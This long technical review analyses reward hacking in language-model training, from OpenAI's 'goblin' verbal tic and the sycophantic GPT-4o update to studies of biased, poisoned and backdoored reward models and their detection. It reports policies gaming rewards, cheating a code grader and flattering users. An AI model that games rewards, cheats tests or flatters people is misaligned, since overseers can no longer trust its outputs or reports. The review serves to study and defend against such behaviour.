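OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so researchers began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, but if one answer in 10,000 had contained "goblin" before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have contained it afterwards.

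The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 complained that the word "goblin" came up in almost every conversation and gave examples such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins". That is one person's impression, but OpenAI's staff had noticed the increase too.

The problem had not shown up as a falling evaluation score or an odd training metric. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so someone grading one answer at a time would have had little reason to object.

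Researchers then looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one used a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explains some of the difference, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. The pattern helped researchers narrow their search, but it didn't establish that a reward was responsible.

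Direct tests by people outside OpenAI could easily miss the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of short tests. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post took these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, although it quoted Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, which had seen the creature words in its own traffic. Ten answers are too few to rule out a rare habit. If a model uses a word in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten will contain no examples about 90% of the time. The tests also asked about creatures, whereas ChatGPT's habit was to use them as metaphors.

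### Comparing rewards with and without the words

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI doesn't report the size of the advantage or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, 16 or more would be positive only about 1% of the time. The researchers presumably compared several rewards and reported the most striking one, which makes a chance result more likely. But this reward belonged to the personality that produced most of the goblins, so chance is a poor explanation.

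It is less clear which feature of the answers raised the reward. Comparing answers to the same task removes differences between tasks, but answers that mention goblins may still differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose half of all answers are playful, and the reward is one point higher for those but does not depend on creature words. If 10% of the playful answers and 1% of the others mention a goblin, the answers with goblins will still score 0.43 points higher on average, because 91% of them are playful, compared with 48% of the rest.

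*RATE* (2024), a method for explaining reward models, addresses this problem. Even with unlimited data, comparing ordinary answers with and without a feature doesn't generally isolate the feature's effect. The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect,

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\,]$$

where R is the reward, x the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they have the feature. Usually the data contains only one of the two, so researchers have to construct the other. *RATE* also estimates the effect separately for answers that already have the feature and for those that don't, because adding a goblin might change the reward by a different amount than removing one.

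The distinction affects how far a habit can spread. If the reward in the example favours only playfulness, training can make every answer playful, but the share with goblins will level off at about 10%. If the word itself earns a bonus, the share can keep rising. OpenAI concluded that it had rewarded creature metaphors unusually highly, but the comparison it published can't distinguish between these two explanations. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by adding a bias on purpose. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies learned to exploit a lexical bias added this way.

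To test an existing reward model, *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a pair, keeping its content but neutralizing features such as formatting, length or tone. It then measures how much the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one changes. If a preferred answer with a goblin scores 2.0, the rejected answer 1.5 and the rewritten answer 1.2, the lead changes from 0.5 to −0.3 and the preference flips. When no valid rewrite is available, *DynaCF* sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, the same value it gives a pair whose lead did not change.

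Hahm and colleagues tested reward models for a preference for the word "AI" by having GPT-4.1-mini write matched answers to 1,000 prompts, with and without the word but otherwise similar in content. Three reward models built with methods meant to make them more robust all favoured the answers with "AI", one of them in 96.8% of pairs. But the researchers' experiments with public reward models showed that a reward model can pass such a test and still amplify the word if the policy tends to use it in its better answers. A team therefore needs to compare both ordinary outputs, which indicate the habits training will reinforce, and matched answers, which help to explain why.

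Both comparisons require someone to suspect a feature first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and tests them with altered answers. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six potential biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. A sample this small is more likely to reveal common biases than rare ones.

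### How the goblins spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other responses. Researchers tracked how often the words appeared with and without the prompt during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 2% to 10%, the rate without it would rise from 0.02% to about 0.1%.

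OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This is plausible because the same weights produce every personality. But the company doesn't describe a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether something else was raising both rates.

It also proposes a feedback loop, in which developers reuse the model's outputs as training examples.

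| Step in the proposed loop | Evidence OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| A reward encourages playful style | This was the purpose of the Nerdy reward |
| Some rewarded outputs contain creature words | Outputs with the words tended to score higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| The words become more common in new outputs | Mention rates rose during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Developers use model outputs for supervised fine-tuning | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" |
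| The model uses the words even more readily | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 did |

The last two steps have the weakest support. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the fine-tuning examples contained the words or how many of those came from models trained with the Nerdy reward. It also doesn't report training a model without those examples to see whether it used the words less often.

OpenAI also doesn't explain how it chose the outputs for fine-tuning. If it ranked them with the Nerdy reward, then it used the same reward both to train the policy and to select the fine-tuning data. But even a random sample would have included some goblins, because the policy was already producing more of them.

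In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the goblins to study when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each run. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen used the word in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. Training with a playful-mentor prompt had a much more local effect, with the word's frequency about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others.

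Across 15 prompts and four learned behaviours, a habit tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Earlier training could also make later habits spread more widely. When Zhao and colleagues first used unrelated web text to train the model to answer under the playful-mentor prompt as it would by default, the gap for goblins shrank from 61.9 points to 51.3, and the gap for cheating on coding tests disappeared.

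These results support only part of OpenAI's explanation. They suggest that training under a playful prompt may not be enough to make a model mention goblins in every context. If OpenAI reused outputs containing the words as examples for ordinary prompts, that reuse may have done more to spread them. The results come from fine-tuning small models on written examples, so they don't show how far a reward would spread the same habit in a much larger model.

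### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words, and it filtered examples containing those words out of its training data. Besides goblins and gremlins, the researchers had identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Filtering by word can't remove a similar habit that uses different words.

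Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. This was to be expected, since that personality used them most, and it doesn't mean the model itself had changed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy responses excluded from the comparison.

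Employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which suppresses the words without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction. OpenAI's account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair.

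Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts without knowing which words to look for. They added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers under its default prompt, but not under the training prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama, and didn't fall under the training prompt. If OpenAI's models had responded the same way, users of the Nerdy personality would still have seen goblins, but most other users would not have.

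The method also worked in a reinforcement learning test where the policy could cheat the program that graded its code. Without the penalty, the policy cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt. With it, the policy cheated in at most 0.2% of its answers and kept most of its gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but prevented most of that gain.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

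In April 2025, a year before the goblin report, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

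The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

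A new reward can change what a policy learns even if the existing rewards stay the same. Suppose the main reward takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer and a new user-feedback reward adds 1 point. If user feedback has 20% of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.2 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.1 points. The switch happens at one third, so a developer who tests only a small weight could miss that a larger one rewards flattery.

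Lambert says the new signal came from a reward model and overpowered the main rewards. OpenAI doesn't say how it converted the ratings into a reward or how much weight it gave them.

The company had three main sources of evidence about the model's behaviour before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
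| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Extended conversations with the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers didn't name it as a problem either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague objections against the positive test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

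### User approval in both training and testing

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as part of the reward and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, the policy learns to agree more and then gets higher approval in the A/B test. This resembles metric interference, except that the evaluation used new ratings from users instead of reusing a reward model's score.

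New ratings still can't correct a preference that users share. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy an answer that encourages a bad decision and regret it a month later. An immediate rating or a brief A/B test would miss that regret.

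The use of user approval in both training and evaluation can't explain the whole failure. OpenAI doesn't report which A/B measures improved, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The offline evaluations, which OpenAI doesn't describe as based on user ratings, also missed the sycophancy. OpenAI says they weren't broad or deep enough to catch it. The expert testers were the closest to independent evaluators, because they judged the model's behaviour by OpenAI's published principles as well as their own impressions.

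On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and it began a full rollback the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would revise how it uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

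As another remedy, OpenAI planned to let users choose from several default personalities. ChatGPT later offered this choice, and training for one of the personalities, Nerdy, produced the reward that favoured goblins.

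## Experiments with known biases, independent judges and repaired reward models

OpenAI had to trace the goblins back to the reward that favoured them. Researchers who add a bias to a reward themselves know from the start which part of the score is wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this in a test environment called CHERRL. Its reward model is a language model that marks answers against a written marking scheme, or rubric.

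### Four biases added to a judge

CHERRL uses two judges. The first marks each answer against the rubric, and its mark is the clean reward. The second only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature, and returns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The policy is rewarded with

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where b is the second judge's verdict and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers log both parts, so they can watch the two rewards separate. The average gap is half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of answers have it.

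Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. Each run used a reward with one of four biases. The verbal bias favoured particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The format bias favoured a rigid three-part structure, and the tone bias favoured blessings and reassuring closings. The self-praise bias favoured claims that the answer had met the request well.

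The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find them in time. Similarly, selection in the quotation example can't spread a feature that no sample contains.

The researchers defined the start of exploitation as the first step at which the reward gap and the feature's share among top-scoring answers had each passed a set threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The in-domain test was IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others.

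| Dataset | Bias added | Exploitation began | In-domain test | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Before training | – | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct | Verbal | Step 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| HealthBench | Before training | – | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
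| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench | Verbal | Step 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Compared with training on the clean reward, training on the biased rewards lowered in-domain test scores by 3 to 11 points. Two of the HealthBench policies still scored higher than the original model, so a team that compared them only with that model would have seen a small improvement and missed the larger one that a clean reward would have produced.

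The general benchmarks showed weaker signs of the exploitation. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, three of the six exploiting policies scored higher than the policy trained on the clean reward, and none differed from it by much more than two points. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's judge may also favor some of the habits these policies learned. All six scored lower on WritingBench, but mostly by half a point or less.

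Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. In the first 60 steps, before exploitation began, it was less common in good answers than in bad ones, with an odds ratio of 0.53 on VerInstruct and 0.57 on HealthBench (1 would mean no association). The three biases that the policy exploited by about step 120 had odds ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. This fits the quotation example, where a feature spreads according to its bonus minus the loss in quality it causes. Six runs with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, though the biases appeared in the same order when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

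The format bias was also slow to spread after the policy had found it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others. A larger bonus didn't speed this up, since on VerInstruct the format's share among top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at all three bonus sizes.

Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B, so the clean reward lacks the added bonus but keeps any bias that model has. The clean reward was also part of the training reward, so it isn't an independent evaluator. CHERRL also has no selection stage. But its logs show that a shared evaluator would have reported the biased score in these runs, which kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell.

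### Finding the start of exploitation in training logs

A developer with an ordinary reward model has no clean score to compare with. The researchers therefore built a detection agent that is given only what such a developer would have: the training step, prompt, answer, total score and rubric. The agent, a language model with tools for sampling answers and running Python, compares early and late answers and guesses what has changed. It then counts the suspected feature at steps in between to narrow down when it became common, and reports a starting step with examples.

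The best version was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps with the same underlying model, so the specialized procedure seems to help. Simpler monitors that judged each sampled step separately missed three of the six runs completely, even when they could read the scores. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks fine, and the problem is visible only when someone compares it with answers from earlier in training.

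The agent was better at identifying when a change happened than what had changed. In the run with the tone bias, it dated the change only seven steps late but described the fault as padding with meta-commentary. All six runs contained an exploited bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without one. The agent costs about five cents a run, so a developer could afford to check its alarms by hand.

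### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, put a similar detector inside the training run. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and the reward becomes

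$$r' = r - \lambda\, n$$

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of listed habits that the answer shows, and λ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when no answer triggers it any more. The method is called Dynalize.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on short stories, with and without the penalties. Each task had an outside benchmark and its own reward model trained on human preferences.

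| Task | Training reward | Reward model's score near the end | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score rose throughout, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. In both tasks, a team that used the reward model to compare the methods' finished policies would have picked the one with the lower benchmark score.

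The habits were easy to see on inspection. By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Repetition also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning traces for stories that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

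GLM 5.2 also graded both benchmarks, so it might have favoured policies that avoided the faults it had listed. Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, grade the same counselling conversations. Their scores showed the same decline without penalties, and the penalized policy led by at least as much as under GLM 5.2 (0.46 and 0.64 points on a six-point scale, against 0.45). Self-preference is therefore an unlikely explanation for the counselling result. The story result still depends on GLM 5.2 alone.

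### A retrained reward model with new faults

Each penalty corresponds to a flaw in the reward model. Baldo and colleagues used the penalties to build about 15,000 new comparisons for counselling, each pairing an answer that triggered no penalty with an answer that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on the new reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing. In a run with penalties, they found 15 habits, which they describe as mostly different from the first 20.

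Some old faults survived, such as asking several questions in one reply. One new fault looks like an overcorrection. Many of the original penalties were for long-winded replies, and the new list includes replies so short that they seemed dismissive, such as "Night." The choice of training pairs may also have preserved some faults. Good examples had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so any bias missing from the list could pass into the new comparisons.

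Retraining on known faults is therefore weak protection if the same reward model is then used for another long training run. Measuring accuracy did not reveal this weakness, just as it did not reveal the poisoned reward models in *Best-of-Venom*. Meta's repeated retraining of its Llama 2-Chat reward models was importantly different because each round used new human judgements of the latest policy's answers, while Baldo and colleagues retrained once and chose the preferred answers automatically.

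### Editing the reward model

Retraining can be avoided if the fault is simple enough to remove directly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last layer of a reward model, which turns its internal representation h of an answer into a score by multiplying it by a list of weights w. They first train a small network to recognize named attributes in the representation, including length, formatting, confidence, sycophancy and emoji use. For each attribute a, they calculate the direction $C_a$ in which the representation tends to move as the attribute increases, then reduce the weights along it:

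$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\, \frac{w^{\top} C_a}{C_a^{\top} C_a}\, C_a$$

The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 1, the edited score has no linear correlation with the attribute on the data used for the calculation. But an attribute such as length can also reflect real quality, and a full edit would discard that information. Liu and colleagues therefore choose λ separately for each attribute and limit how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary comparisons.

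For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores and applies up to four edits. It doesn't need labels showing which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On a third test, made of pairs in which the better answer has the less attractive style, it rose from 32.8%, well below chance, to 50.8%, about chance.

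Liu and colleagues then used one edited reward model, based on Mistral-7B, for two of the three jobs. In separate experiments, it picked the best of up to 256 answers and supplied the reward for GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no other role, graded the results. These are its grades after GRPO. Quality is out of ten, and lower numbers are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
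|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Word counts show that the edit made answers shorter. The improvement in quality is less certain because it appears for only one policy and depends on Claude's preferences. If Claude marks down long answers even when the detail is useful, an edit that shortens them will seem to improve quality. Claude is also the only check on the sycophancy figures.

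Afrin and Shihab (2026) describe this weakness of a single outside judge mathematically in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They consider a researcher who compares several reward models, each with its own error, against one trusted judge. Whenever the judge scores an answer too low, all the reward models appear to score it too high by the same amount, so the judge's mistakes look exactly like a bias that the reward models share. A second trusted judge solves the problem if its errors are unrelated to the first's. The researcher measures the reward models' apparent mistakes against each judge separately, and the judges' errors cancel in the covariance between the two sets. Afrin and Shihab recommend two different kinds of judge, such as a language model and a program that checks facts exactly.

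BiasReducer also works only on attributes that someone has named. It could reduce a bias toward emoji, but it would leave a planted bias toward Coca Cola in the weights unless a developer had thought to list that attribute.

### When ensemble members disagree

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, in the hope that a policy can't exploit the same flaw in all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this using a larger gold model as the standard, as in the scaling-law experiments. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model.

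When the researchers made 25% of the training labels noisy, best-of-N selection still over-optimized if it used the ensemble's average score, but not if it used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average. With PPO, these last two methods reduced over-optimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

The quotation example shows why the rule for combining scores matters. If one of five reward models adds 1.5 points for a made-up quotation, the average bonus is 0.3. This is less than the 0.5 points that the quotation loses in quality, so selection would remove made-up quotations. If two models have the bias, the average bonus is 0.6, and the quotations would spread again, though slowly. Taking the lowest score would stop them as long as at least one model doesn't have the bias. If all five have it, every rule gives the full bonus and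 the models don't disagree.

Afrin and Shihab make this precise. Let each of J judges have errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The error variance left in the average score, and the expected disagreement between judges, are

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The error variance of the panel's average and the expected variance of the judges' scores around that average add up to σ², the error variance of a single judge. Any error that doesn't appear as disagreement therefore remains in the average. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only 40% of the variance, and the panel is equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above two.

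Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes the remaining error more harmful. If the errors are normally distributed, the judges' average score overstates the quality of the best of K answers by at most √(2v log K), where v is the error variance left after averaging (assuming no offset shared by all answers to the prompt). For best-of-32, if each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ = 1, the limit is 2.6 points with one judge, 2.0 with five correlated judges and 1.2 with five independent ones.

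The judges' scores alone can't reveal the error they share. Suppose five reward models all score an answer 8. The answer might deserve 8, or it might deserve 6 and have a feature that all five overrate by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much of this error reward models share in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

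Reward models from the same pretraining run were poor checks on each other. Each overrated answers selected using another model from that run, while reward models from other runs gave the same answers significantly lower scores. The gap persisted in larger models. Accordingly, ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single reward models. In their 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, but both started from models pretrained on the same text. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the experiment may therefore have understated reward hacking.

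Some faults persisted even in the more varied ensembles. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and the assistant overused formulaic layouts. Every member had learned these preferences from the same data. Poisoned comparisons in a shared dataset would probably have the same effect, since each member would learn the attacker's preference whatever its random seed. Training members on separately collected data, a defence that the *Best-of-Venom* experiments partly tested, could lead them to disagree, although with a backdoor the disagreement would appear only on prompts that contain the trigger.

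Eisenstein and colleagues had the same problem with evaluation. They first graded the policies with a larger T5 reward model, but it had been trained on the same preference data as the other reward models, so they added PaLM 2 as a grader that had not been trained on that data.

Combining scores also requires a common scale. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so one reward model might score every answer to a prompt five points lower than another does, and the lowest score would then always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls each pair of scores towards zero. Even with this correction, they found that using the lowest score worked less well than using the average, the median or the average with a penalty for disagreement, whereas the lowest score had worked well in the earlier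 ensemble experiment.

More recent work supports both the benefit of averaging reward models and its limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close enough to the true reward on the original policy's answers, gains under one carry over to the other, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. Averaging can't bring the scores closer to the true reward where all the models are wrong in the same direction. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four models from different families judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and their average confidence was the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. One of the judges was the policy itself, which may have made the panel easier to exploit, but the other three were fixed models from other developers.

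### What each check costs

In the training runs by Baldo and colleagues, one reward model scores about 102,000 answers, with 512 answers at each of 200 steps. If the team saves ten versions of the policy and tests each on 500 prompts, an outside judge has to grade only 5,000 answers.

| Check | Extra judgements | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One outside judge, used on ten saved versions | 5,000 | Errors it shares with the reward model |
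| Four more reward models in a training ensemble | About 410,000 | Errors that all five share |
| People comparing one version with the original | About 800 | Rare features, and faults that people like |

An outside judge is often a much larger model than a reward model, but even at twenty times the price per answer, it would cost less than the ensemble. Because the judge leaves the reward unchanged, it only helps a team detect faults, while an ensemble can prevent some of them during training.

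Ensembles can save compute by sharing most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three output layers. Both reached similar gold scores in PPO, but the separate models each took three passes over the data, while the shared model took one pass in total. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which separate small adapters (extra trainable layers inside a shared model) resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. Since reward models with the same pretraining overrate the responses that the others select, sharing weights probably also makes disagreement between members a less useful warning.

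Human grading needs the fewest judgements because the team can reserve it for important versions, as Meta did. About 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that the new version wins only 45% of the time. But a planted product mention in 1% of answers would appear in only about eight of them. A word count over all 5,000 test answers would be a better way to find the mentions and cost almost nothing.

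### An experiment that covers all three jobs

No known experiment has poisoned a reward model used in training or filtering and compared evaluation by that same model with evaluation by a separate one. Such an experiment would need only four policies, one for each way of assigning a clean and a poisoned reward model to training and filtering. Grading doesn't change a policy, so both reward models could grade all four, which would cover all eight ways of dividing training, filtering and evaluation between them.

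| Policy | Selects the fine-tuning data | Supplies the reward in PPO |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clean reward model | Clean reward model |
| B | Poisoned reward model | Clean reward model |
| C | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
| D | Poisoned reward model | Poisoned reward model |

The clean and poisoned reward models should start from the same weights and learn from the same comparisons, except for the 5% that the researchers poison. This makes the clean model a good control but a poor independent evaluator, because it shares its starting weights and the other 95% of its comparisons with the poisoned one. Human raters and a third reward model, with different pretraining and separately collected preferences, should also grade all the policies.

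The experiment should test both a backdoor and an always-on bias, such as praise for a product. Policy A can serve as the control for both, so the experiment needs seven policies. Running it five times, with newly chosen poisoned pairs and newly trained reward models each time, would bring the total to 35 policies.

The policy's original fine-tuning data should be clean, so that the reward model is the only source of the bias. The policy should already praise the chosen product in about 1% of its answers. Best-of-32 selection could then raise that share to at most 28%, and the researchers could compare the measured share with this limit. For the backdoor, some of the prompts used for selection and PPO must contain the trigger. Poisoning the reward model alone may still have no effect after PPO, as Sanderson and colleagues found. If the backdoor fails, an extra version of policy D with poisoned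 fine-tuning data would show whether it failed because only the reward model was poisoned.

At each stage, the researchers would record

- the reward models' clean accuracy, and the bonus they give the feature in matched pairs of answers;
- the share of answers with the feature in the original policy, among the selected answers, after fine-tuning and during PPO, with and without the trigger;
- the KL divergence from the original policy;
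- average scores and win rates against the original policy from all three reward models, and win rates from people for the final versions.

Even an unpoisoned reward model will overrate a policy trained on its scores, so the experiment has to separate that ordinary inflation from the effect of the poison. Let $w^{\text{own}}$ be a policy's win rate under the reward model that trained it and $w^{\text{people}}$ its win rate with human raters. The extra concealment is

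$$\left(w_D^{\text{own}} - w_D^{\text{people}}\right) - \left(w_A^{\text{own}} - w_A^{\text{people}}\right)$$

If policy D wins 90% of the time under the poisoned reward model and 45% with people, its gap is 45 points. If policy A wins 85% under the clean reward model and 60% with people, its gap is 25 points. The poison then accounts for 20 points of policy D's gap. Win rates can't rise above 100%, so the researchers should check that the average scores show the same pattern.

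Researchers should also save ten versions of each policy during PPO and use each evaluator to select one. Comparing the selected versions would measure how much harm a biased evaluator does when it is used only to pick the version for release.

As an easier first test, researchers could add a round of rejection sampling to CHERRL before GRPO begins. They would know the exact size of the bias and wouldn't have to train a poisoned reward model. The test wouldn't show how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs to produce a bias of that size.
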